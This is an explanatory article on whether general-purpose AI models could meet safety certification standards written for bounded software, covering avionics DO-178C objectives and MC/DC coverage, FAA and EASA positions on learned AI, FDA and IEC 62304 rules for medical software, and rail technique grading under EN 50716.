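# Can general-purpose AI models meet safety certification standards written for bounded software?

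## What does software certification promise, and what is a general-purpose model?

Safety certification is a formal finding, by a public authority or an accredited assessor, that a product meets the safety rules for a stated use. Airliners need it before they can carry passengers, and railway signalling systems need it too. Many medical devices need certification in a looser sense, such as clearance or approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States.

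All of these products now run on software. To certify it, people have mostly relied on a specification, in which the developer states in advance what the software must do and under which conditions. The developer then shows that the software does what the specification says and nothing else. This approach suits an autopilot or the dosing program in an infusion pump, because each has a bounded job. The AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude do not, since the same model will translate a letter, write a program or discuss a rash, depending on what somebody types. Whether such a model could pass depends a good deal on what certifiers check and on what exactly they would be certifying.

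### From a hazard to a stack of evidence

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, treats all certification as the scrutiny of an argument that uses evidence about a system to support claims about its safety. In his example, the argument begins with a hazard, a fire in an aircraft's cargo hold. One remedy is an automatic system that detects and puts out fires, but engineers then have to ask how that system could go wrong. It might miss a fire or go off when there is none. Rushby notes that a system that does the wrong thing, or something unintended, is often worse than one that does nothing.

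The next step is to grade each possible failure by its effect. For large airliners, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses five grades, and its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets a maximum probability for every grade except the lowest, which covers failures with no safety effect. Minor failures give the crew a little more work. Major ones significantly reduce safety margins and may injure people. Hazardous ones can kill a few people, or overload the crew so badly that they can't reliably fly the aircraft. Catastrophic ones kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. These must be "extremely improbable", which means a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, about once in a billion hours. Designers must also assume that any single part can fail during a flight, however unlikely, and show that no such failure leads to a catastrophe.

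Rushby gives a derivation of the one-in-a-billion figure. Suppose a manufacturer builds 100 aircraft of one type, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. The fleet accumulates about 10⁷ hours. Suppose also that each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failures apiece, or 100 in all. To prevent such failures over the fleet's whole life, the rate of each must be no more than about 1/(10⁷ × 100), or 10⁻⁹ per hour. This limit is rough, since it still allows about one expected catastrophe across the fleet. Historical accident rates lead to the same figure. Earlier airliners had around one serious accident per million hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of those. That makes 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together, and dividing by the same 100 failures gives 10⁻⁹ again. Modern fleets have thousands of aircraft that fly far more hours, so the first calculation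 no longer fits them, but the number is still used as a convention.

Severity then determines the integrity level, the grade of rigour the developer must work to. Avionics has five, the design assurance levels (DALs) A to E, and the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* matches each to one of the five grades of severity. The required level also depends on the type of aircraft. If a system's failure could cause loss of control, level D may be enough on a small drone, but an airliner would need level A.

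Finally, the developer must provide evidence, and the amount required depends on the level. For avionics software, the usual standard is DO-178C, from the industry body RTCA. It sets objectives for plans, requirements, reviews and tests, with more objectives at higher levels.

Rail engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 up to 4. The table below gives the failure rates for each SIL from IEC 61508, the generic industrial standard for safety electronics, as reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022). The medical software standard, IEC 62304, has three classes and no failure rates. According to the software company MathWorks, the developer assigns the class based on the worst hazardous situation that a software fault could cause, after accounting for any protection outside the software. An independent valve that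 caps the flow from an infusion pump can therefore lower the class of the pump's software.

| Field | Level | What a failure could do | Target rate for the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics | DAL A | Catastrophic: several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less |
| Avionics | DAL B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ per flight hour or less |
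| Avionics | DAL C | Major: significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less |
| Avionics | DAL D | Minor: slight loss of safety margin | 10⁻³ per flight hour or less, for reference only |
| Avionics | DAL E | No safety effect | None |
| Rail | SIL 4 | The worse the hazard, the lower the tolerable rate and the higher the SIL | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour |
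| Rail | SIL 3 | As above | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Rail | SIL 2 | As above | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| Rail | SIL 1 | As above | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| Medical | Class C | Death or serious injury | None |
| Medical | Class B | Injury, but not serious | None |
| Medical | Class A | No injury | None |

The medical rows may change, because a draft second edition of IEC 62304 would replace classes A to C with two levels, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). The edition was still a draft in late October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), so the three classes remain in force.

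### Why level A does not mean one failure in a billion hours

The 10⁻⁹ in the top row applies to an event on the aircraft, such as losing all flight controls. It doesn't mean that level A software fails once in a billion hours. DO-178C explicitly warns, in a passage Daniels and Tudor quote, that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". Hardware parts corrode and crack, and engineers can count how often. Software doesn't wear out this way. It fails because somebody made a mistake, and it fails again whenever the same circumstances recur. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run without a fault for 35,040 hours, which looks like an excellent record, and then fail on 29 February 2020.

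The FAA uses levels because engineers can test a simple system exhaustively but not a complex one. With a complex system, they either cannot list every state it might enter or cannot run that many tests. They rely instead on development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and code, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same approach. Replying to a comment from Airbus, EASA explained that for development errors it translates the target "extremely improbable" into a level of confidence in the development process, for example level A.

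The targets are failure rates, but the evidence is all about correctness, and a higher level just requires more of it. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because it isn't obvious why more evidence of correctness should make failures rarer. He favours an answer from earlier work by Bertolini and Strigini and by Littlewood, in which the evidence raises the probability that the software is perfect. Perfect here means that it will never have a safety failure however long it runs. One can then think level A software more likely to be perfect than level B software without measuring a failure rate for either. This account is plausible, but it came after the practice it justifies, and Rushby says the question has received little attention. The standards also don't all agree. IEC 61508 recommends some statistical testing of software, though Daniels and Tudor think such testing can't achieve all it is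 meant to.

Level A approval is therefore mostly evidence of how people built the software. That matters a lot for AI models because people build them very differently.

### Right requirements, and who says so

Certifiers distinguish validation from verification. In EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024), validation means determining that the requirements are correct and complete, while verification means determining that the product meets them. Suppose the requirements for a fuel-management program give the exact order in which it should pump fuel between tanks. Verification establishes that the program follows that order, and validation establishes that doing so keeps the aircraft balanced and the engines supplied. A program can pass verification and still bring the aircraft down if its requirements are wrong, and by Rushby's account most software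 errors come from wrong requirements.

In medicine, "validation" has a slightly different meaning. The trade site Medical Device Network quotes the FDA's definition of software validation as confirmation that the specifications "conform to user needs and intended uses" and that the software consistently meets its requirements. The FDA's "validation" therefore includes part of what an avionics engineer would call verification. Under either usage, someone must first write down the requirements.

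A standard such as DO-178C is usually not the law. For large airliners, the law is a US federal regulation, section 25.1309, which requires equipment to work properly and failures with worse effects to be rarer. The FAA's advice on how to show compliance, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), recognises DO-178C as an acceptable means, "but not the only means". Similarly, under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), a manufacturer in Europe may use another method if it gives an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it. The FDA also describes its guidance documents as recommendations, not enforceable duties.

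This freedom is limited in practice, because anyone who wants to replace an objective in DO-178 has to show that the substitute serves the same intent. Rushby complained that the previous edition left most of those intents unstated. A company proposing a new way to certify an AI model will therefore first have to work out what the objectives it wants to replace were meant to achieve.

### Networks, frozen or learning, narrow or general

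A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by repeatedly making small adjustments until the outputs on example data are correct often enough. A small network may have thousands of weights, and a large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions or more.

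The FAA treats AI that stops training when it goes into service very differently from AI that keeps learning in use. In a frozen model, which the FAA calls "learned AI", the weights no longer change after deployment. The FAA's example of machine learning already in aviation is ACAS X, the newest family of systems that warn pilots of possible collisions. Its designers used machine learning to develop its models of risk. ACAS X stores the result as tables of numbers rather than as a neural network, but here too the learning happens beforehand, and engineers can examine one fixed version. If they retrain it, the new version has to go through safety assurance again.

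A still-learning model keeps changing its weights during use. For instance, a maintenance monitor might update its baseline for a healthy engine after every flight. No authority can examine each version, since there may be a new one every day. The FAA regards these systems as a research topic and thinks they may need new regulations, perhaps with recurrent certification.

Whether a model is general-purpose is a separate question from whether its weights change. Developers train a narrow network for one task with defined inputs and outputs, such as finding the runway in a camera image. They train a general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, on broad data, and users give it many different tasks through open-ended instructions. The large language models in today's chatbots are general-purpose models. Their weights are usually fixed during use, so a conversation changes only the text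 the model receives. When users notice that a chatbot has changed, the usual reason is that they are using a new version.

The difficulty with a general-purpose model comes from defining its intended function, not from changes in the model. Certifiers first want to know this function, the particular job for which the system needs approval. EASA (2026) suggests that authorities begin by asking what task an AI system should support, where the boundaries of its operational domain lie and what nobody should use it for. The maker of the runway network can answer these questions in a page, but the maker of a general-purpose model can't really answer them until somebody picks a use.

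### Three ways to take the question

"Can a general-purpose model meet the standard?" has at least three meanings, and the answers differ.

Meeting a certification standard may mean that the model itself, including its weights, satisfies one already in force, for instance every DO-178C objective for its level. The FAA says its existing guidance for software and complex hardware is "not adequate to address learned AI implementations". This applies to the small runway network as well as to a chatbot. The exception is software at the lowest level, such as passenger entertainment, which has no safety effect. Its maker only has to show that it doesn't interfere with anything important, so a language model in a seat-back screen could presumably pass.

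Saying that a general-purpose model can meet certification standards may also mean that a system containing the model passes. This is closer to how aviation works, because, as Rushby explains, authorities certify aircraft software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine. The FAA expects its regulations, which concern function and hazard, to be adequate for frozen AI even though its guidance is not. If the rest of the system catches the model's errors before they do harm, the manufacturer can use that to argue for certification. But certification on that basis may show very little about the model, because it depends mostly on the rest of the system.

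The remaining possibility is that the model passes a new standard written for such models. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. In June 2026 it released a further draft of its technical guidance, which covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules). It also listed large language models among the emerging technologies for discussion at its conference that September. EASA says that AI "cannot lower safety expectations", but a standard that accepts different evidence for the same expectation is a different standard, and a model could pass it while failing DO-178C.

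## How does avionics certification tie code to requirements?

To comply with DO-178C, the most critical software must meet all 71 objectives that apply to it. An objective is a result that the developer must demonstrate, for instance that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. Rapita Systems, which makes testing tools, counts 43 of the 71 as verification objectives in its handbook *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*. Holloway and Graydon (2018) point out in *Explicate ’78* that the activities in DO-178C are only suggestions, which a developer can replace if the certification authority agrees. But EASA expects anyone using DO-178C to satisfy every objective that applies at the software's level.

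Most of the objectives concern a chain that runs from the aircraft's requirements down to the instructions its processor executes. In an invented example, the software controls a thrust reverser, which slows the aircraft after landing by turning part of a jet engine's airflow forwards. The pilots can lose control if the reverser opens in flight, so the safety assessment has put its software at level A.

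### From a sentence about the aircraft to a line of code

The developer first writes five plans, covering certification, development, verification, version control and quality assurance. The authority reviews these plans, then the development work, the test evidence and the finished package. A project generally has to pass each review before moving on to the next.

System engineers study the hazards and then write the requirement that the thrust reverser may deploy only if the pilot has selected reverse thrust and the aircraft is on the ground.

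The software team turns this into high-level requirements. A computer can infer "on the ground" from a switch in each of the two main landing gear legs that closes when the leg carries weight. The team writes that the software shall command deployment when, and only when, the pilot has selected reverse thrust and at least one main leg carries weight. The added "when" is needed because software that never opened the reverser would satisfy the system engineers' sentence. Even at level D, the developer must show that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, trace back to them, and are accurate and consistent.

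Low-level requirements come next, and are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them. Condition A is true when the pilot has selected reverse thrust, B when the left landing-gear leg carries weight, and C when the right leg does. The requirement is that the output, Deploy, equals A and (B or C).

Some software requirements don't come from any system-level requirement. In DO-178C, these are derived requirements, and the developer has to pass them back to the safety engineers. For example, the switches may flicker at touchdown, so a designer might decide that the program should ignore any weight signal shorter than a tenth of a second. The safety engineers may care about this because deploying the reverser late lengthens the landing roll.

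The source code takes one line of Ada, a programming language common in avionics:

`Deploy := A and (B or C);`

A compiler then translates the line into object code, the numeric instructions that the processor runs. Rapita Systems estimates that writing source code takes 5% or less of the total effort.

Traceability means that documented links connect everything from system requirements to lines of code, in both directions. Engineers can follow the links down from a requirement to check that it has been implemented, or up from a line of code to see why it exists. The upward direction is stricter in practice. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that code with no requirement behind it counts as a fault at certification, even if it works correctly.

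Tests trace to requirements too. If the programmer forgot the right leg and wrote A and B, a test based on that code would check that the reverser stays shut when only the right leg carries weight, and it would pass. The requirement says the reverser should open in that case, so a test based on it would fail and reveal the error. For this reason, DO-178C gives no credit for tests derived from the code.

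At the higher levels, the person who checks an item also cannot be its author. Level B requires this independence for some checks, such as whether the source code complies with the low-level requirements and whether the algorithms are accurate. Level A requires it for more of them.

### What each level adds

The totals in the table below come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the requirements-based tests have exercised. The last column gives the minimum number of tests needed to achieve the required coverage for the reverser's single line.

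| Level | Objectives | Structural coverage required | Tests for the reverser line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), plus everything at level B | 4 |
| B | 69 | Decision coverage, plus everything at level C | 2 |
| C | 62 | Statement coverage | 1 |
| D | 26 | None, though tests must cover every high-level requirement | No minimum |
| E | 0 | None | None |

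The largest step is from level D to level C, which adds 36 objectives. At level D, the developer must show that the finished program satisfies the high-level requirements, with little scrutiny of the steps in between. Objectives about low-level requirements start at level C.

Level B, for software whose failure might kill a few people, adds seven objectives. Six concern whether the requirements, design and code are verifiable and compatible with the target computer, and the seventh is decision coverage. Level A, for software whose failure might destroy an airliner, adds only two more objectives, MC/DC and a check on object code that doesn't correspond to any source code, but it also requires more independent checking.

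The committee behind DO-178C gave little explanation for the code coverage it requires at levels B and C. In *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, Holloway looked for reasons in the official supporting document. For level C, he found only that the committee "deemed satisfactory" statement coverage, and the entry for level B is about as brief. The choice of MC/DC for level A is better documented. The committee wanted developers to explore all the logic in level A software but recognised that this was impractical, so it compromised on a method that engineers had adapted from hardware testing and tried on three aircraft programmes.

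### Four tests out of eight

In DO-178C's terms, A, B and C are conditions and the whole expression is a decision. Three conditions, each true or false, give eight combinations.

| Test | A: reverse selected | B: weight on left leg | C: weight on right leg | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | True | True |
| 2 | True | True | False | True |
| 3 | True | False | True | True |
| 4 | True | False | False | False |
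| 5 | False | True | True | False |
| 6 | False | True | False | False |
| 7 | False | False | True | False |
| 8 | False | False | False | False |

Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement at least once. The program has only one line, so any one of the eight tests is enough. Test 2 alone would meet the requirement, even though it would still pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and".

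Decision coverage requires the whole expression to be true at least once and false at least once. Tests 2 and 6 achieve this. But a program that ignored the landing gear and set Deploy equal to A would pass both tests and still open the reverser in mid-air if the pilot selected reverse thrust.

MC/DC requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay fixed. B can do this only when A is true and C is false, because the reverser stays shut if A is false, and "B or C" is already true if C is true. That leaves tests 2 and 4, which differ only in B. The same reasoning for C gives tests 3 and 4. For A, at least one leg must carry weight, so there are three possible pairs: 1 and 5, 2 and 6, or 3 and 7. Tests 2 and 3 are already in the set, so adding either 6 or 7 is enough. Tests 2, 3, 4 and 6 therefore achieve MC/DC.

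Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n independent conditions, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ, according to *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001). The tutorial was written for DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard, but the requirement carried over. The difference hardly matters with three conditions, and NASA's software handbook allows engineers to test every combination where that is practical. It matters much more for long expressions. The tutorial reproduces a count of some 20,000 logical expressions in five level A avionics units, of which about four-fifths had a single condition but two had 36 or more. An expression with 36 independent inputs has about 69 billion combinations, which would take nearly 22 years to test at 100 per second, while MC/DC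 could need as few as 37 tests.

The number of tests also depends on how the programmer writes the logic. The reverser line could have been "(A and B) or (A and C)", which always gives the same answer. Under DO-178C, each appearance of A is a separate condition, so this version has four conditions. No test can change one A without changing the other, so engineers have to analyse the logic to show that each one matters. The programmer could also split the line in two, first computing "B or C" and then combining the result with A. Tests 2, 4 and 7 then achieve MC/DC for each half separately, but none of them checks that weight on the right leg alone lets the reverser open.

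### What coverage is for

Engineers write tests from the requirements, then measure MC/DC coverage (often loosely called "MC/DC testing") to check whether those tests were thorough. The measurement can also reveal code that doesn't trace to any requirement.

Suppose a programmer added a maintenance switch, M, so that mechanics could open the reverser in the hangar, and then forgot about it. The line now reads (A and (B or C)) or M. No requirement mentions M, so no test sets it to true, and every test passes. Statement coverage misses the problem because the tests execute the line, and decision coverage misses it because the outcome has been both true and false. MC/DC reveals it because M has never changed. If M had its own statement, which ran only when M was true, even statement coverage would have revealed the problem.

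The engineers have to find out why the gap exists. They may have missed a test, the requirements may be incomplete, or the code may be unnecessary. If mechanics do need the switch, somebody has to write the requirement, the safety engineers have to assess it, and the new tests must come from that requirement. Otherwise, the engineers have to remove the switch. Requirements-based tests show that the intended functions work. Coverage analysis supports the claim that the software has no unintended function by finding any code those tests did not run.

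Coverage doesn't prove the claim, though. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets in the reverser line and writes (A and B) or C. The program then opens the reverser whenever the right leg carries weight, even if the pilot hasn't touched the lever, so it could open during the take-off run. Tests 2, 3, 4 and 6 all pass, and they achieve full MC/DC for both the faulty line and the correct one. Using test 7 instead of test 6 would have caught the mistake.

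There is a similar problem with "or". Hayhurst and colleagues note that only a test with both inputs true can distinguish an ordinary "or" from an exclusive one, which is true when exactly one input is true. The four tests never put weight on both legs, so they would pass a program that wrongly used an exclusive "or" and kept the reverser closed once the aircraft was fully on the ground. A careful engineer would test both situations because the requirement covers them, and DO-178C relies on engineers to write good tests before anyone measures coverage.

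Two further checks address weaknesses in line-by-line measures. From level C upwards, the tests must exercise the connections between components, such as the one that carries the switch readings to the reverser logic. At level A, the developer must also examine the object code that the compiler produces. One line of source can become many instructions, and the compiler may add some that have no counterpart in the source, such as a check that a number is within range. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests covering every source statement might reach 75% or less of the object code. Developers can automate much of this work. In *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software*, Brauer, Dahlweid and Peleska (2015) describe tools they built to perform both checks for an Airbus control system. The authorities accepted the method at level A.

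### What the method takes for granted

The most important assumption is that the specification is complete enough. DO-178C is about correctness, and Holloway and Graydon explain that software meeting its requirements is safe if those requirements include everything needed for safety. But the requirements come from a separate process. Suppose the switch in the right leg sticks in the closed position and the pilot selects reverse thrust in flight. The program will open the reverser, as its requirement specifies. System engineers have to decide whether one switch is enough, and testing the program against the requirement won't show whether it is. Holloway and Graydon also found that DO-178C lists completeness among the qualities its documents should have, but has no specific objective requiring developers to demonstrate it for the software requirements.

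The method also needs a design that people can read. A reviewer can compare "at least one main leg carries weight" with "B or C" and see that one follows from the other. Much of the evidence consists of judgements like this, and a reviewer can make them only if each step is small and its terms have meanings a person can understand.

Small units are also easier to test. The reverser's four tests are easy to find because the logic has three inputs and one output. Under DO-178C, a project's coding standard should limit complexity, and Rapita Systems advises level A developers to avoid decisions with too many conditions. Large programs pass because developers break them into pieces they can specify and test separately.

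Finally, tests are useful evidence only if behaviour is repeatable. If the reverser stays shut in test 4, the same inputs should keep it shut on every flight. Ordinary software is repeatable in this way as long as "inputs" includes whatever the program has stored. Daniels and Tudor describe a program whose counter can go no higher than 65,535. The program works correctly that many times and fails on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. Its behaviour is still repeatable, but a tester who looks only at the external inputs will miss the fault, so the requirements and tests have to cover stored values too.

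Even where these assumptions hold, nobody has fully explained why the objectives are sufficient. When Holloway and Graydon tried to write out the argument implicit in DO-178C, they could find no stated reason why meeting most groups of objectives was enough. Committee members largely agreed on which objectives they needed, but not on why. The main evidence for the method is its record. Before regulators recognised DO-178C in 2013, Holloway wrote that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error. However, that record is little evidence about software that correctly implements a bad requirement.

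### Models, objects and proofs

DO-178C has three technology supplements, which adapt its objectives for developers who use particular techniques. (A further companion document, DO-330, covers trust in software tools.)

DO-331 covers model-based development, where engineers draw the software's behaviour as a diagram that a computer can simulate. LDRA's *DO-178C demystified*, a briefing from another toolmaker, explains that one kind of model replaces high-level requirements and another replaces low-level ones. The reverser's logic might be a diagram with an "or" block feeding an "and" block, from which a tool generates the code. Simulating the diagram can earn partial credit towards some testing objectives. The developer still has to run certain tests on the real computer, and covering every block in the diagram usually can't replace structural coverage of the code.

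The second supplement, DO-332, covers object-oriented programming. Programmers using this style define a general type, such as "landing gear sensor", and then more specific types that can stand in for it. A substitute may lack behavior that the rest of the program relies on. One remedy in DO-332 is for each specific type to pass all the tests of any general type it can replace.

DO-333 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish what a program does. It changes the evidence most, because proof can replace some of the testing. Holloway and Graydon say part of the background came from researchers at the University of York and the company QinetiQ, who studied how to argue that proof is at least as convincing as the tests it replaces. The group that wrote DO-333 considered this research.

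For the reverser, an engineer would write the requirement as a formula and use a program called a prover to check that the code matches it for every combination of A, B and C. Given the line with misplaced brackets, the prover would find the failing case, in which A is false and C is true. It can also check an expression with 36 inputs without running 69 billion tests, although proofs about larger programs can be difficult.

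When a proof replaces a test, there is no test run whose code coverage can be measured, so DO-333 sets other objectives for the same purpose. These include checking that the set of requirements is complete and searching for code that can't be traced to any requirement. A proof needs requirements written in an unambiguous notation, and it can't show that they were the right requirements. A proof about source code also doesn't cover errors introduced by the compiler or the processor, so some testing on the real computer is still necessary.

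### No credit for a predicted failure rate

None of this produces an estimate of how often the reverser's software will fail. The committee behind DO-178B had hoped to set numerical requirements for the probability that errors remain after verification, but it concluded that the available methods weren't trustworthy enough. A developer could still propose a reliability model, justify it in the certification plan and ask the authority to agree. *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)* (Holloway, 2015), a message to a mailing list on system safety, reproduces the relevant passages from the 1992 and 2011 editions of the standard.

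The passage in DO-178C is shorter and no longer includes the sentence inviting developers to propose a model. It concerns methods that predict reliability from development data, such as the structure of the software or the rate at which engineers find defects. DO-178C gives no guidance on them because "currently available methods do not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Holloway thinks one could reasonably conclude that acceptance of these models fell between 1992 and 2011. Developers can still propose a statistical argument, since authorities can accept other means of compliance, but they have to make it without guidance from DO-178C.

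The evidence DO-178C requires relates to failure rates only indirectly, through confidence that faults are rare. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) note in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* that nobody expects the final assurance work to uncover faults, and that finding some would cast serious doubt on the whole development process.

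## How do medical-device and rail standards differ from avionics?

A company can show the FDA how often its medical software gets the right answer, but that evidence earns almost no credit under DO-178C. Rail engineers work more like avionics engineers, relying on requirements, traceability and independent checks. But the European rail standard also rates individual techniques, and it rates machine learning "not recommended" at every safety integrity level. Machine learning is therefore easier to get approved in medicine than in rail.

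### Medical software: classes and hazards

IEC 62304 covers the development and maintenance of medical software, and its requirements depend on how much harm the software could cause. Class A software can't injure anyone once protections outside the software are taken into account. The manufacturer must write requirements for it and test the finished program against them. Class B software could cause a minor injury, so the manufacturer must also document the architecture and check the individual units of code and how they fit together. Class C software could kill or seriously injure someone, so the manufacturer must also produce a detailed design for every unit.

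LDRA notes that this detailed design isn't required for class A or B software, although in practice companies do some verification and testing on every class. Avionics developers must write the equivalent, called low-level requirements, from level C upwards, so the requirement starts at a lower severity.

IEC 62304, *Medical device software* (2006), has no counterpart to the MC/DC coverage criterion used in avionics. The manufacturer sets its own criteria for accepting a unit of code, and the standard doesn't specify how much of the code the tests must exercise. Traceability runs from the requirements to the tests and the risk controls.

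Medical-device manufacturers use the risk management standard ISO 14971 to work out which risk controls they need. A risk control is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. For example, a pump that delivers morphine into a patient's vein might run ten times too fast, which is a hazardous situation, and the resulting harm is that the patient stops breathing. The manufacturer estimates how likely and how severe this harm is and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the manufacturer adds a control, such as a valve that limits the flow, then verifies that the valve works and hasn't created a new hazard. Once the pump is on sale, the manufacturer has to keep collecting information from hospitals and revise the analysis if something unexpected turns up.

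Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks, but not how often software fails. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device rules, says manufacturers choosing a software class must assume a failure probability of 1. For example, they must assume that a pump's software will eventually run the pump too fast, and base the class on what would then happen to the patient. The institute adds that this assumption applies only to choosing the class, a limit manufacturers tend to overlook.

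ISO 14971 differs more sharply from avionics standards in letting a manufacturer argue that a device's medical benefit outweighs a risk that can't practicably be reduced any further. In avionics, a function whose failure could bring down an airliner has to meet the target of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour, however useful the function is.

The plan to replace classes A to C with two levels is still some way from taking effect. By July 2026, the committee had dealt with nearly 1,500 comments on its first draft and was about to issue a second. The Johner Institute thinks publication may slip to 2029. Meanwhile, some members of the German committee are discussing a way for manufacturers to keep a distinction similar to B and C within the new upper level.

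Complying with IEC 62304 is evidence that the manufacturer built the software carefully, but it isn't enough to get a device onto the market. According to IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015), the standard does not cover validation and final release of the device, even if the device consists entirely of software. A separate body, which in the United States is the FDA, has to judge whether the device is safe and useful for patients.

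### What clinical data can establish

The FDA regulates software according to its maker's intended use. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists several uses that Congress has excluded from this regulation, including hospital administration, general wellness and patient records. Congress also excluded some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Two companies could therefore sell nearly identical programs and only one would need the FDA's permission.

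For software that does count as a device, there are three main routes to market:

| Route | Typical device | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Moderate risk, similar to an earlier device | "Substantial equivalence" to a device already legally on the market, in intended use, technology and performance testing |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, but novel | That the device is reasonably safe and effective, with no earlier device to compare it with |
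| Premarket approval | High risk | Safety and effectiveness, supported by clinical evidence |

The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, by the Congressional Research Service's count, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most went through 510(k), which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one. A device authorised through De Novo, the route for new types of device, can serve as that earlier device, so each new type of AI device makes similar devices easier to bring to market.

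In a hypothetical example, a company trains a network to flag possible bleeding in brain scans. To test it, a panel of radiologists labels 1,000 scans that the company kept out of the training data. The panel finds bleeding in 300 scans, and the network flags 285 of these, or 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 92% to 97%. The network also wrongly flags 70 of the other 700 scans, or 10%. A reviewer can compare these figures with those for an earlier device, or for radiologists working unaided, without knowing what any of the network's weights do.

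Avionics certification would have to rely on process evidence, because nobody would approve a level A function for giving the right answer in 95% of trials. Medicine can accept such a figure partly because a radiologist usually reads the scan too, and partly because a radiologist working alone also misses some bleeds. The figure is also measurable, since a few hundred cases are enough to estimate an error rate of 5%, though far too few to estimate a rate of one in a billion.

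Clinical data have limits even in medicine. The 95% applies to scans like those in the sample, and the network may do worse at a hospital with older scanners or different patients. Clinical data are also much better evidence about a diagnosis than about control software. A trial of the morphine pump on 300 patients could easily miss a coding error that appears only when a nurse changes the dose while the battery is low, so careful development under IEC 62304 matters more for the pump. A 510(k) also doesn't always involve new clinical data, since bench tests may be enough to show equivalence.

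### Changes agreed in advance

The FDA has traditionally evaluated a device once and expected it to stay largely the same. A significant change generally requires another submission, such as a new 510(k). This is awkward for AI developers, who expect to retrain their models as they gather more data. The FDA proposed an alternative in 2019, Congress authorised it in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in August 2025.

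A manufacturer can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original submission, describing the changes it expects to make and how it will assess each one. If the FDA agrees to the plan, the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective. It may have to update the label or notify users.

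The company with the brain-scan network might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. Its plan would describe the new training data, the test set and the pass mark, such as finding at least 95% of bleeds on images from both the old and the new scanners. Only a version that passes can go out to hospitals. The company could not use the same plan to add skull-fracture detection, because that would be a new intended use.

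Avionics has no established equivalent of the medical-device change control plan. In the FAA's view, a retrained model must go through safety assurance again. A change control plan avoids this by setting the test before the new version exists, so it works best when the manufacturer can say in advance what will change and what would count as a good result.

Such a plan doesn't help when the device stays the same but the hospital around it changes. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has since told the agency to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee devices after deployment.

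### Rail: grading the techniques

Europe's standard for railway software is EN 50716, which the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC) published as *Railway Applications* (2023). It replaced EN 50128, which covered signalling and train protection software, and EN 50657, which covered software on board trains. CENELEC gave its national members until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards.

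Most of the method in CENELEC's rail standard would be familiar to an avionics engineer. Developers break the requirements down in stages and verify each stage. CENELEC acknowledges that nobody can yet prove that a safety program of any real complexity is free of faults. Besides SIL 1 to 4, the standard has a level called Basic Integrity for functions whose effect on safety falls below SIL 1.

Rail standards differ from avionics standards mainly in how they treat methods. DO-178C sets objectives and lets developers propose their own activities, while EN 50716 lists techniques in tables and grades each one by safety integrity level (SIL). A technique may be mandatory (M), highly recommended (HR), recommended (R) or not recommended (NR), and a dash means there is no recommendation either way. Developers must give written reasons if they leave out a highly recommended technique or use one that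 is not recommended. The grades for SIL 1 and SIL 2 are always the same, as are those for SIL 3 and SIL 4.

| Technique | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully defined external interfaces | HR | HR | M |
| Traceability | R | HR | M |
| Impact analysis when software changes | R | HR | M |
| Defensive programming (code that checks for abnormal values) | – | HR | HR |
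| Diverse programming (several versions of the same function) | – | R | HR |
| Formal proof of components | – | R | HR |
| Statement coverage | R | HR | HR |
| Branch coverage | – | R | HR |
| Dynamic reconfiguration (rearranging the software while it runs) | – | NR | NR |
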